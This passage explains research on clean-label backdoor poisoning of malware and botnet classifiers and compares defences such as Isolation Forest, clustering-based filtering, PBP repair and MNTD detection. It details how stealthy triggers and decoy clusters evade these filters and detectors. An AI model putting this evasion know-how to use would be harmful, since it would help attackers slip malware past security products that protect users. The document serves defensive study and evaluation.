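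These losses limit an attacker who wants to reuse existing malware. If a file's chance of still working after the change is independent of its chance of fooling the classifier, an attack with a 44% success rate would get only about 21 of 100 existing malware files past the classifier in working order. But Severi and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could write new programs to suit the trigger.

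### Three ways to filter the training set

Severi and colleagues then tried to remove the poisoned files before training. They reduced each file to its 32 most important features and adapted three existing methods.

The spectral signatures method looks for the direction in which the files of one class vary most. If x is a file's row of features, m is the average row for the class and v is that direction, the file's score is

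score = ((x − m) · v)².

A file far from the average along v gets a high score. If the poisoned files have shifted the class in a common direction, v should point roughly towards them, and deleting the files with the highest scores should remove them. Severi and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 15% of the benign class.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked out when this is sure to succeed. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, D the distance between the average poison and the average clean file, and σ² an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The two groups are separable if

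D² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

Here 6,000 of the 300,000 benign files were poisoned, so ε is 0.02 and D must be at least √300 (about 17) times σ, which is a very large gap. The method can work with a smaller gap, but without the guarantee.

Tran and colleagues found that raw pixels didn't separate poisoned photographs from clean ones well enough. They used the inner layers of a neural network because the network amplifies the backdoor pattern as it learns to rely on that pattern. LightGBM has no such layers, so Severi and colleagues had to use the features themselves. The poisons of Tran and colleagues were also mislabelled, so they were photographs of one kind of object among photographs of another. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method of Tran and colleagues on poisoned photographs whose labels looked correct, and in most of the trials the method found none of the poisons.

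HDBSCAN is a clustering method that looks for dense groups. It links nearby files into a tree of groups within groups, and *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) recommends it because it can find groups of differing density. The user doesn't have to know how many groups there are. Since thousands of files with the same trigger should lie close together, they may form a tight group of their own. Severi and colleagues measured how tight each group was with the silhouette score,

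s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a file's average distance to the other files in its group and b is its average distance to the files in the nearest other group. They then deleted files from each group with a probability that depended on the group's score. They required a group to have at least 3,000 files, so an attack with 1,500 poisons would have been too small to form one.

Isolation Forest looks for unusual files by counting how many random cuts it takes to separate each file from the rest. Each cut splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen feature. Anomalies need fewer cuts because they are few and different, according to Wikipedia's *Isolation forest*. A 1 GB file among files of a few megabytes will probably be alone after the first cut on file size, while a typical file needs many cuts. The method averages the number of cuts over many random trees.

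Such a method can catch 6,000 poisons that resemble one another because each tree normally uses only a small sample, 256 files by default in Weka's *IsolationForest*, a widely used implementation. With 2% of the benign class poisoned, a tree's sample contains only about five poisons, and an Independent trigger makes them different from the other files.

### Results on LightGBM

Without a filter, the attack with rare values succeeded 40.7% of the time, the one with neutral values 44.2%, and the one with the Combined trigger 16.8%. All three used the 17 features and 6,000 poisoned samples.

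| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Good files removed | Precision (%) | Attack success afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 2.1 | 28.8 |
| Rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 3.6 | 25.8 |
| Rare values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 34.9 | 0.8 |
| Neutral values | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 2.1 | 33.2 |
| Neutral values | HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 3.5 | 29.5 |
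| Neutral values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 34.3 | 0.8 |
| Combined | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| Combined | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 2.2 | 16.3 |

Isolation Forest stopped both Independent attacks. Against the one with rare values, it removed all 6,000 poisons along with 11,184 good files, so its precision was 6,000 / 17,184, or about 35%. The company would lose just under 4% of its goodware. The true precision may be higher, because the published counts of good files removed may include the poisons. Spectral signatures deletes exactly 15% of the 300,000 benign files, or 45,000 in total, and its published count of good files removed is also 45,000. If the counts do include the poisons, Isolation Forest removed only 5,184 good files and its precision was 54%.

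Against the Combined attack, the same filter, Isolation Forest, removed 204 poisoned files and 8,927 clean ones, a precision of 2.2%. This was barely better than chance, because 2% of the benign files were poisoned and deleting 9,131 of them at random would have removed about 183 poisoned files. The attack succeeded about as often after filtering as before.

Spectral signatures did no better. Deleting 15% of the files at random would have caught 900 of the 6,000 poisons. The method caught just over 960 in each Independent attack, but only 328 in the Combined attack. HDBSCAN beat random deletion against the Independent attacks, but it also deleted about a third of all the goodware. Both methods did worse than chance against the Combined attack, probably because its poisons have more typical values than the average harmless program, so a filter that deletes odd files tends to miss them.

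The success rates after filtering are harder to interpret. Spectral signatures cut the rare-value attack's success rate from 41% to 29%, although the method removed barely a larger share of the poisons than of the goodware. On the neural network, HDBSCAN removed half of the poisons in the same attack, yet the attack's success rate rose from 59% to 65%. Differences of this size may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. Isolation Forest's effect on the Independent attacks is too large to be explained by chance, and it held for the neural network too.

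In these tests, a defender could stop the strong attacks but miss the weak one. Severi and colleagues argue that clustering has trouble with the Combined attack because goodware is so diverse that it naturally contains many dense groups, such as programs built with the same tools. In 2024, they proposed another defence based on clustering. Other researchers have tried to find the backdoor by inspecting the trained model.

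### Why the filter failed on the full set of features

Isolation Forest's success depended on looking at only 32 features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all 2,351, it found only about 1% of the poisons. The random choice of features accounts for much of this. A trigger of 17 features takes up 0.7% of the full list, so fewer than one cut in a hundred uses a trigger feature. A tree built from 256 files normally stops after eight cuts. The chance that at least one of the eight uses a trigger feature is

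1 − (1 − 17/2351)⁸ ≈ 0.06.

In the other 94% of cases, the trigger does not affect how quickly the file ends up alone. If eight of the trigger features are among the 32 that the defender keeps, the chance that it does rises from 6% to 1 − (1 − 8/32)⁸, or about 90%.

This seems to conflict with the original description of the method, in which Liu, Ting and Zhou reported in 2008 that it works well in data with many irrelevant attributes. But the other features of a Windows program are relevant to a search for unusual files. Harmless programs differ greatly in their imports, text and sections, so the forest finds many unusual files that have nothing to do with an attack.

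Dilution can't fully explain this, though. In the PDF experiment the trigger covered 30 of 135 features, and Isolation Forest still found only 12.5% of the poisoned files. That trigger was the Combined type, which Isolation Forest also missed when run on 32 features.

A defender therefore has to choose the right features before knowing what the trigger is. Ranking them by importance worked here because the attacker had used a similar ranking. An attacker could choose less important features to avoid the filter, but the backdoor would probably be weaker.

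### The same strategies on newer data

The 2021 results suggested that an attacker had to choose between strength and stealth. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested this again in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, using the 2018 version of EMBER and the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. They trained LightGBM on a fifth of each training set, with an overall poisoning rate of 1%. The trigger had 17 features for EMBER 2018 and 19 for EMBER2024.

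They also varied which goodware carried the trigger. In half of the tests they chose the files at random, as in the original attack, and in the other half they chose goodware whose features resembled those of malware. Such files lie close to the decision boundary, so the model relies more on the trigger to classify them correctly. The last row of the table shows a new strategy that picks neutral values that also tend to occur together in real files.

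| Strategy | 2018 data, random goodware (%) | 2018 data, malware-like goodware (%) | 2024 data, random goodware (%) | 2024 data, malware-like goodware (%) | Poisons found by Isolation Forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, rare values | 77.7 | 97.9 | 15.7 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Independent, neutral values | 69.7 | 98.9 | 15.4 | 99.0 | 99.7–100 |
| Combined | 46.9 | 86.9 | 7.2 | 72.3 | 0–2.6 |
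| Neutral values that occur together | 28.8 | 79.3 | 11.4 | 98.9 | 1.1–10.3 |

The original attack, with randomly chosen goodware, was much weaker on the newer data. With malware-like goodware, the Combined attack succeeded 87% of the time on one dataset and 72% on the other, and Isolation Forest detected almost none of its poisons. The new strategy succeeded 99% of the time on the 2024 data, where Isolation Forest detected about a tenth of the poisons. An attacker who carefully chooses which goodware carries the trigger may therefore make the attack both effective and hard to detect.

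Some of these averages are unreliable because each comes from only three runs and the results varied widely. The standard deviation was about 18 percentage points for the Combined attack on the 2024 data and 19 for the new strategy on the 2018 data. Utomo and colleagues also changed only rows of features and never built the corresponding files. They restricted themselves to features that should be changeable in real files, but some of the programs might not run, or the trigger might not fit them. An attacker would also need thousands of harmless programs that resemble malware and can carry the trigger, and these may be harder to collect than harmless programs in general.

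Spectral signatures did far better in these tests than in the original ones. With malware-like goodware, the method found 59% to 98% of the poisons with rare or neutral values while deleting only 2% of the files. Scaling may explain part of the difference. Utomo and colleagues standardised the features, which puts them on a comparable scale, whereas Severi and colleagues don't mention doing so. Without this step, file size, which runs into the millions, would largely determine the direction in which the files vary most, and the method would mainly delete very large programs. Even with scaling, the method found less than 10% of the poisons that used the new strategy's stealthy triggers.

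## Finding triggered samples by clustering the training set

Filters for unusual files tend to miss stealthy triggers because each poisoned file looks ordinary by itself. In 2024, Severi and colleagues, a team that included two designers of the original attack, proposed a defence that searches for groups of files with the same trigger. HDBSCAN, which also groups files, had deleted about a third of the goodware in the earlier tests. The new defence uses fewer features and evaluates each group by how well a model trained on other files predicts its labels, rather than by how tightly its files are packed.

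Severi and colleagues first tested three existing defences from image recognition on a neural network that uses records of network traffic to detect a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. Spectral signatures did about as well as chance. With 7,152 poisons in a training set of about 143,000 samples, its 1,000 most suspicious samples included 54 poisons on average, compared with about 50 expected in a random 1,000. A refinement called SPECTRE did slightly better, with 32 poisons in its top 400 where chance would give 20, but it often failed to finish. Activation clustering, which sorts samples into two groups using the network's last hidden layer, never found the poisons. All three methods rely on the network's inner layers, and Severi and colleagues suspect that the small networks common in security separate poisons less clearly than large image networks do.

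### How the defence works

The defence runs before the final model is trained and doesn't require any goodware that the defender already knows to be clean. It starts by training a decision tree to find the most informative features. Such a tree picks splits that reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels in a group are:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of malicious files. A group that is half malicious has an entropy of 1. If a split on the timestamp divides it into two equal groups, one 90% malicious and the other 10%, each has an entropy of about 0.47, so the split has removed 0.53. The features that remove the most entropy are the most informative. The defender keeps 16 of them for malware. For network traffic, Severi and colleagues kept only four of about 1,100.

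Cutting the feature list makes clustering possible, because with thousands of features almost every file is far from every other. It also removes most of the natural variety among programs, which had kept Isolation Forest from detecting the trigger. The defender assumes that the trigger uses informative features, which is reasonable for the known attacks because they use features with a large influence on the model.

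Next, the defender clusters only the files labelled benign. An attacker who wants malware to pass as goodware, and who can't change labels, has to put the trigger in goodware, so all the poisons should be among these files. The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, starts from files with many close neighbours and extends each group for as long as it finds more files nearby. Like HDBSCAN, it determines the number of groups itself. Files with the same trigger have the same values for several of the 16 features, so most of them should end up in a few clusters.

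The defender then treats the largest cluster as clean, adds all the malicious files to it, and trains a model on the result. This assumes that the poisons are a minority and that few of them are in the largest cluster. Later steps would not remove any poisons in that cluster, because the defender never scores it.

The model now predicts the labels of the files in every other cluster, and the defender calculates the average loss for each cluster. A low loss means that the model, so far trained only on the trusted goodware, classifies the cluster as goodware too. A poisoned cluster should have a high loss because the trigger has replaced the values of informative features, and the model hasn't yet been trained to associate these new values with a benign label.

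Unusual goodware also has a high loss at first, so the defender doesn't reject anything yet. The clusters with the lowest loss join the trusted set, the defender trains a new model on it, and the remaining clusters get new scores. Each round makes the trusted set more varied, so the model may come to recognise goodware that it got wrong before. Adding one cluster at a time would give the most precise scores but require training a model for every cluster. Severi and colleagues instead added 5% of the clusters in each round and stopped when the trusted set contained 80% of them, a threshold they chose because it worked well in their experiments. The process takes about 16 rounds of training, which is practical with decision trees or a small neural network.

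The defender can delete the remaining clusters or patch them. Patching keeps the files' rows but overwrites their most important features with values drawn at random from the trusted set. It has to overwrite at least as many features as were used for clustering. If the overwritten features include the trigger, patching removes it and leaves the rest of each row available for training.

### An example with five clusters

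Suppose a training set contains 10,000 benign-labelled files and OPTICS finds five clusters. The losses in the table are invented. The defender accepts one cluster per round and does not know that cluster E is poisoned.

| Cluster | Files | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Loss in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer programs | 5,000 | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| B: installers | 2,400 | 0.20 | Trusted | Trusted |
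| C: developer tools | 1,500 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Trusted |
| D: device drivers | 700 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| E: assorted programs with a trigger | 400 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.80 |

In the first round, the drivers' loss is almost as high as that of the poisoned files. It falls as the installers and developer tools join the trusted set, perhaps because some of these programs were built with the same compilers as the drivers. The loss of cluster E barely changes, since no trusted file has the trigger. A loss of 1.80 means that the model gives a typical file in E only about a 17% chance of being benign. The defender accepts the drivers in round 3, which brings the trusted set to four of the five clusters, or 80%. The defender then deletes or patches E.

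The rule rejects the worst fifth of the clusters even when there has been no attack. If cluster E had been a family of harmless but unusual laboratory programs, the defender would have deleted all 400, and the classifier might well have blocked such programs later. If two of the five clusters had been poisoned, the fixed threshold would have left one of them in the training set.

### Results on malware

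The 2024 version of the paper tests the defence on malware, using LightGBM and a sample of 60,000 EMBER files. It compares the fixed 80% threshold with a version of the defence that uses changes in the loss to decide what to filter out.

| Overall poisoning rate (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | Fixed threshold (%) | Loss-change version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.42 | 20.98 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 98.67 | 6.22 | 7.03 |

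At a 4% poisoning rate, both versions stopped nearly all of the attack. At 2%, the fixed threshold left about a third of it. It seems odd that fewer poisons would be harder to remove. A smaller group may be less likely to form its own cluster, but each figure averages only two runs, so one bad run could also explain the result. For example, results of 2% and 40% would average 21%. The loss-change version looks more dependable, but more runs are needed to be confident of that.

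The filtered classifiers wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless files. The rate for EMBER's baseline model was under 1%, but that model had ten times as much training data. At a 2% rate, a product that scans a million harmless files would raise about 20,000 false alarms, which may make a defence impractical even if it removes the backdoor.

### Results on network traffic, and the trouble with patching

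The version that Severi and colleagues published in October 2025 covers only network traffic. They used recordings of the Neris botnet, divided into 30-second windows, with counts of connections, packets and bytes as features. The task is different, but they did more runs and compared deletion directly with patching. The table gives the results for boosted trees when the attacker used the stronger of two triggers.

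| Overall poisoning rate (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | After deletion (%) | After patching (%) | F1 after deletion (%) | F1 after patching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 85.93 | 90.61 |
| 0.5 | 85.80 | 6.45 | 10.95 | 94.84 | 93.19 |
| 1 | 88.45 | 0.15 | 9.75 | 95.43 | 93.37 |
| 2 | 85.75 | 0.00 | 9.30 | 87.13 | 92.64 |
| 5 | 79.90 | 0.00 | 10.95 | 96.50 | 95.27 |

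Patching is supposed to give up a little protection in exchange for a more accurate model than deletion produces. It did give up protection, and the attack still succeeded around 10% of the time at four of the five poisoning rates. But its F1 score was better than deletion's at only two rates, and at the other three it was worse on both protection and F1. Patching's average F1 score was about one point higher, and it usually caused fewer false alarms, but a defender couldn't count on it to help. It also damages good files. For example, a driver that receives an office program's timestamp and version number becomes a row of numbers that matches no real file.

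The neural network did much worse. After deletion, its F1 score was 46% to 65%, and 11% to 32% of the poisons remained in the trusted set. Severi and colleagues describe the defence's effect on accuracy as minimal, which may be fair for boosted trees but is hard to accept for this network unless it performed nearly as poorly before deletion.

The attacker's other trigger imitated the normal relationships between traffic features. Many more of the samples poisoned with it escaped detection. For the boosted trees, 31% to 65% of these samples ended up in the trusted set. Severi and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the stealthier trigger is also less effective.

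### What stealth costs the attacker

In the original attack on malware, too, the stealthy Combined trigger succeeded less than half as often in real files as the easily detected Independent ones. If stealth always reduced an attack's success that much, a defender could tolerate missing the stealthy attacks.

Utomo and colleagues measured the drawback more closely by keeping the trigger's features fixed and changing only their values. They tried four strategies besides those already described. The first used values that point to a harmless program, and the second used such values only if they were neither too rare nor too common. The third used each feature's 95th percentile, a value near the top of the usual range. The fourth used values copied from typical harmless programs. In the table, the poisoned files are harmless programs that resemble malware, and they make up 1% of the training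 set. "Caught" is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest found.

| Trigger values | Success, 2018 data (%) | Caught, 2018 data (%) | Success, 2024 data (%) | Caught, 2024 data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to goodware | 88.7 | 98.6 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
| Point to goodware, moderate frequency | 95.4 | 90.3 | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| 95th percentile | 93.7 | 6.3 | 92.7 | 29.1 |
| Copied from typical goodware | 42.7 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

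Isolation Forest caught none of the poisons with values copied from typical goodware, but the attack's success rate was only 43% on one dataset and 67% on the other. When the attacker put the same values into randomly chosen goodware, the attack succeeded less than 6% of the time.

An attacker can avoid most detection while giving up far less success, though. On the 2018 data, switching from neutral values to the 95th percentile lowered the attack's success rate by about five percentage points, while the share of poisons that Isolation Forest caught fell from nearly all to about 6%. Utomo and colleagues also tried the 5th and 50th percentiles and reported the one that worked best, so an attacker who had to guess might do worse. Even so, a defender can't assume that a poison that escapes detection is weak.

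Clustering did better than the other filters against these stealthier triggers. HDBSCAN found between 27% and 44% of the poisons with 95th-percentile values or with neutral values that often occur together. Isolation Forest found between 1% and 29%, and spectral signatures found less than 10%. But Utomo and colleagues don't report how many good files HDBSCAN deleted, and deleting good files was its great weakness in the 2021 tests. They also measured the attack's success only without filtering, so it is unclear how well the attack would work with a third of its poisons removed.

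Nobody seems to have tested the iterative defence on these triggers. It might work fairly well when the attacker poisons goodware that resembles malware. Such files lie near the decision boundary, so a model trained on trusted goodware should give them a high loss. Unpoisoned goodware of the same kind would also get a high loss, so the defender would probably discard some of it too.

### How an attacker could get around it

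Severi and colleagues noted in 2024 that an attacker might evade their defence by mixing important and unimportant features in one trigger. Suppose a trigger has 17 features and only five are among the 16 that the defender keeps. The poisoned files then agree in five columns and differ in the other eleven, as unrelated programs do. OPTICS may scatter them over dozens of ordinary clusters, where the good files around them would keep the average loss low. The attacker would still have five influential features to carry the backdoor.

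The objection appears to be untested. Utomo and colleagues always built the trigger from the most important features that an attacker could plausibly change, and they didn't run this defence. The published version of the defence discusses a more extreme case, in which the attacker avoids the important features altogether. Severi and colleagues reply that it is hard to find enough other features that an attacker can change, and that the attack would probably be weaker. That reply is less convincing against a mixed trigger, which keeps some of the important features.

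They also discuss other ways to adapt, again without testing them. An attacker could place some of the poisons in the largest cluster, which the defender trusts from the start. The attacker would need a good estimate of where goodware is densest, and poisons placed there may contribute little to the backdoor. An attacker could also spread the poisons over many clusters by using different triggers for different groups, but each trigger would then appear in fewer training samples and the model would learn it less well.

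The third possibility is to add decoys. The fixed threshold always rejects the worst 20% of clusters, so an attacker could fill that quota with harmless junk that has an even higher loss than the poisons. If there are m clusters and the attacker adds n decoy clusters, the defender rejects 0.2(m + n) of them. The poisons are safe once the decoys fill all of those places:

n ≥ 0.2(m + n), so n ≥ m / 4.

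With 100 clusters, the attacker would need 25 decoy clusters. Severi and colleagues accept that this is easier than the other strategies but point out that it requires changing a lot of the training data, which makes the attack easier to notice. How much data the attacker would have to change depends on the minimum cluster size. A rule based on changes in the loss has no fixed quota for the attacker to fill, which may be another reason to prefer it.

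### Nested Training

*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes Nested Training, which filters the training set with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the defender combines. The method relies on poisoned files being unusually sensitive to noise in their features. An ordinary calendar program has many properties that suggest goodware, so small random changes to a few of them shouldn't alter a model's prediction much. But if a backdoored model judges a file mainly by its trigger, changing one or two of the trigger's values can have a large effect.

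They tested the filter on EMBER with two types of model. Before filtering, the poisoned models detected only 3.42% of the malware carrying the trigger. Afterwards they detected 93.2%, leaving the attacker a 6.8% success rate. This is close to the clustering defence's results at a 4% poisoning rate, but the experiments differ too much to establish which method is better.

Ho and colleagues also found that the triggered malware often evaded models that had never been poisoned. Without poisoning, detection was 3.57% before Nested Training and again 93.2% after it. If the starting figures with and without poisoning refer to similar malware, the poisoning added almost nothing, because the trigger alone was enough to disguise the files. Removing poisons can't improve a model that has none, so some of the benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps because an ensemble is harder to fool than a single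 model.

Nested Training has to train many models, and Severi and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding. Their own defence also takes considerable computation because it retrains a model about 16 times, but most of its rounds use only part of the data.

### PBP: repairing a trained model

A company that buys a finished classifier can't filter the training set because it doesn't have it. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), short for post-training backdoor purification, presents a way to repair the classifier instead. The method works only on neural networks, and the defender needs full access to the network's internal parameters and a small set of files known to be clean.

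The method uses the trigger's effect on the network's neurons. Adding the trigger to a piece of malware changes little in a clean network's activity, but in a backdoored network it changes the activity of certain neurons considerably, and the difference grows from layer to layer until the output changes to benign.

To find these neurons without knowing the trigger, the defender trains a second network from scratch on the clean files. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of the activity they saw in training, including activity caused by poisoned files. The second network has to classify the clean files correctly and also reproduce these stored statistics, so its loss has two parts:

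total loss = classification loss + α × mismatch in means and variances.

The constant α controls how strongly the network is trained to copy the suspect one, and 0.005 worked best. The parameters that receive the largest updates during this training matter most for imitating the backdoored network, so PBP marks the corresponding neurons as suspicious.

The defender then returns to the original network, adds random noise to its parameters, and trains it further on the clean files. In every second round, PBP reverses the updates for the suspicious neurons, which pushes them away from their old behaviour while the other neurons learn as usual. Reversing the updates in every round would damage the network's ordinary performance too much.

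Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on EMBER with the Combined trigger, and on Android apps with a backdoor that protects a single malware family. The clean set was a tenth the size of the training data.

| Data | Overall poisoning rate (%) | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5 | 99.23 | 17.83 | 99.01 | 96.57 |
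| EMBER | 1 | 98.79 | 15.44 | 98.94 | 96.52 |
| EMBER | 2 | 99.43 | 17.83 | 98.98 | 96.57 |
| EMBER | 5 | 99.43 | 17.58 | 98.99 | 96.41 |
| Android | 0.5 | 82.91 | 3.83 | 98.53 | 96.76 |
| Android | 1 | 99.90 | 13.26 | 98.56 | 96.88 |
| Android | 2 | 99.45 | 4.73 | 98.58 | 96.64 |
| Android | 5 | 99.72 | 0.89 | 98.59 | 96.86 |

After repair with PBP, about one triggered file in six still gets through on EMBER. The drop in attack success from 100% to almost zero reported in the paper's summary appears only in some Android tests. The EMBER success rates and accuracies after repair are identical at 0.5% and 2%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. PBP is still a real improvement on the five simpler methods of retraining on clean files that Nguyen and colleagues tried, which all left the attack on EMBER with a success rate above 99%.

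An unpoisoned network also let 70.19% of the triggered EMBER malware through, which agrees with what Ho and colleagues found. Most of the 99% success rate therefore isn't due to the backdoor. PBP also did more than undo the poisoning, since the repaired network detected far more triggered malware than the clean one. The Android attack is a better test of repair, because a clean network let through only 0.01% of the triggered Android malware.

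The repair lowers accuracy. On EMBER, the error rate rose from about 1% to 3.5%, mainly because the repaired network misclassified more harmless files as malicious. Further ordinary training on the clean files recovered some of the loss. For the Android network with 0.5% poison, this training raised accuracy from 96.76% to 98.18%, but it also raised attack success from 3.83% to 5.73%.

PBP loses much more accuracy when the clean set is smaller. With just under 1,000 clean Android apps, about 1% of the training data, it still held attack success to 4% or less, but accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. About 90% of the apps in this dataset are benign, so labeling every app benign would give an accuracy of about 90%. Selective Amnesia, an earlier repair method that makes a network forget its task and then relearn it from clean data, also does worse with less clean data. When Severi and colleagues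 tried it on botnet traffic, a 1% clean set didn't stop the attack, and a 5% set lowered its success rate from 65% to 30%.

Running time is less of an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that their EMBER comparison takes about 20 minutes with a graphics processor, or up to an hour on a 64-core machine without one.

The harder requirement is a clean set with no poisoned files in it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting samples from public malware archives or reusing part of the training data, and on EMBER, reused data worked slightly better than new files. But a defender who suspects the training data can't safely assume that any part of it is clean. Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of a contaminated clean set to future work. PBP also doesn't identify the poisoned files, so a company that repairs its network but keeps the old training set will have the same problem the next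 time it trains a model from scratch.

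## Poisoning designed to pass detection tests

PBP repairs a backdoored classifier, but a company may first want to know whether its classifier has a backdoor. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022; final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested four general-purpose detectors on malware classifiers. The best, MNTD, was fairly good at recognising models with the explanation-guided backdoor of Severi and colleagues. Yang and Chen's team then designed an attack that MNTD missed.

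### A classifier that recognises backdoored models

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) examines the finished model instead of the training files. The defender trains thousands of shadow models, half on clean data and half on data with randomly chosen triggers. The defender then runs the same test inputs through all of them and trains another classifier on their outputs to tell backdoored models from clean ones. To check a suspect model, the defender gives it the same inputs and runs this classifier on its outputs. An optional step called query tuning adjusts the inputs to make backdoored and clean models easier to tell apart. Because the triggers in the shadow models vary so much, the method should also recognise triggers that were not among them.

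Yang, Chen and colleagues trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models on EMBER. They tested MNTD on 128 clean models and 128 with the Combined trigger, at a 4% poisoning rate. With query tuning, MNTD's AUC was 0.919, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 92% of the time. Without tuning, the AUC was 0.800. The setup helped MNTD by drawing its practice triggers from the 35 EMBER features an attacker could change directly, a list the team regards as common knowledge.

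### A backdoor for one family of malware

The backdoor of Severi and colleagues protects any malware that carries the trigger, while Jigsaw Puzzle protects only one author's malware. The reasoning is that criminals have little interest in helping their competitors. Malware from one author tends to share features, so the attacker designs a trigger that works only when those features are also present. As in the earlier attack, the poisoned files are harmless programs with correct labels.

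The main dataset has 134,759 benign Android apps and 14,775 malicious apps from 400 malware families, collected between January 2015 and October 2016. An app counted as benign if no VirusTotal engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. The classifier was a small neural network that took 10,000 yes-or-no features for each app, such as the permissions it requests. The team poisoned 0.1% of the training set, about 100 benign apps.

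The researchers tried to protect ten malware families from detection, one at a time, by changing only the rows. The attack success rate was 74% to 98% on the chosen family and 9% to 66% on other malware. The F1 score on ordinary apps stayed at 0.91 or above, against 0.926 without poison. Including old samples of the family in the training set did little to prevent the attack. When the training data included about two-thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled as malware, the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time on each of three families.

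The team then limited the trigger to features that working code could add to a real app, and ran altered malware in Android emulators to confirm that it still worked. Adding real code tends to introduce extra features, which made the trigger less selective. For four of the ten families, the trigger also protected other malware.

The next table compares MNTD's results, with query tuning, on three of the families and on the earlier attack. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

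| Attack | Trigger | Success on intended malware (%) | Success on other malware (%) | MNTD's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-guided | Real apps | 89.1 | – | 0.862 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Mobisec family | Feature rows | 97.9 | 23.4 | 0.518 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Leadbolt family | Feature rows | 92.7 | 8.7 | 0.545 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Tencentprotect family | Feature rows | 95.4 | 50.0 | 0.533 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Mobisec family | Real apps | 92.5 | 13.3 | 0.524 |
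| Jigsaw Puzzle, Leadbolt family | Real apps | 79.1 | 4.1 | 0.514 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Tencentprotect family | Real apps | 92.0 | 41.8 | 0.521 |

MNTD did no better when the team gave it the exact list of 2,171 features that the attacker could add to real apps. Its AUC was then between 0.476 and 0.515.

Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the backdoor's selectivity. The backdoors in MNTD's poisoned shadow models all protect malware in general, so MNTD isn't trained to recognize selective ones. But the selective attack also used less poison, 0.1% compared with 4% for the explanation-guided attack. The explanation-guided attack used the higher rate because it succeeded only 34% of the time at 0.1%, and the team doesn't report MNTD's score for it at that rate. The lower rate alone might make a backdoor harder to detect.

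MNTD also missed the backdoor for the Cussul family, which was hardly selective, since it let through 66% of other malware. This suggests that the small amount of poison helps the attack evade detection. However, when the team poisoned 0.5% to 1% of the data, in a version where the attacker knew less about the model, MNTD's AUC was still only 0.457 for Mobisec and 0.551 for Leadbolt. It rose to 0.660 for Tencentprotect, the least selective of the three. The small amount of poison and the backdoor's selectivity probably both contribute, and testing the two attacks at the same poisoning rate would show how much.

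Getting past a detector doesn't make a backdoor permanent. Jigsaw Puzzle is the Android attack that PBP later made mostly ineffective.

### Detectors that look at the files

Activation clustering splits the training files in each class into two groups, using the values that a neural network's last hidden layer computes for each file. It assumes that poisoned files produce different values from clean ones. The method reports a class as poisoned if the smaller group contains less than 35% of the class or if the two groups are clearly separate. It had already failed on botnet traffic in tests by Severi and colleagues.

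Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a clean model and a poisoned model for each of three target families. The table gives the size of the smaller group in the benign class.

| Target family | Clean model (%) | Poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 43 | 30 |
| Leadbolt | 31 | 26 |
| Tencentprotect | 32 | 44 |

With the 35% threshold, the method reports two of the three clean models and two of the three poisoned models as poisoned. The separation between the groups was about the same in every case. In the malware class, the smaller group always had 4% of the files, so the method would report poisoning there every time, although the team had not poisoned any malware.

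The group sizes alone show that the method wasn't finding the poisons. The training set had about 90,000 benign apps, so 100 poisons were roughly 0.1% of them. A group with 26% or 44% of the benign apps must reflect some ordinary difference between apps.

STRIP checks files that arrive after training. It mixes each file with many clean ones and measures how much the model's prediction varies, since a strong trigger should produce the same answer in every mix. STRIP had an AUC of 0.801 on a conventional Android backdoor that protected all malware, but between 0.396 and 0.486 on Jigsaw Puzzle. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 15% of clean files, it missed about a third of the triggered files in the conventional attack and about 90% in Jigsaw Puzzle. The team that ran these tests also suspects that STRIP suits images better than feature vectors that are mostly zeros, because adding two such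 vectors produces one unlike any real app's.

The fourth detector, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that makes a model give every file the same label. A backdoored model should need only a small change. For the benign label, the changes it found involved 21 features in the clean models and 20 to 28 in the poisoned ones, so clean models could be fooled by changes about as small as the supposed backdoors.

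### Goodware altered to look like malware

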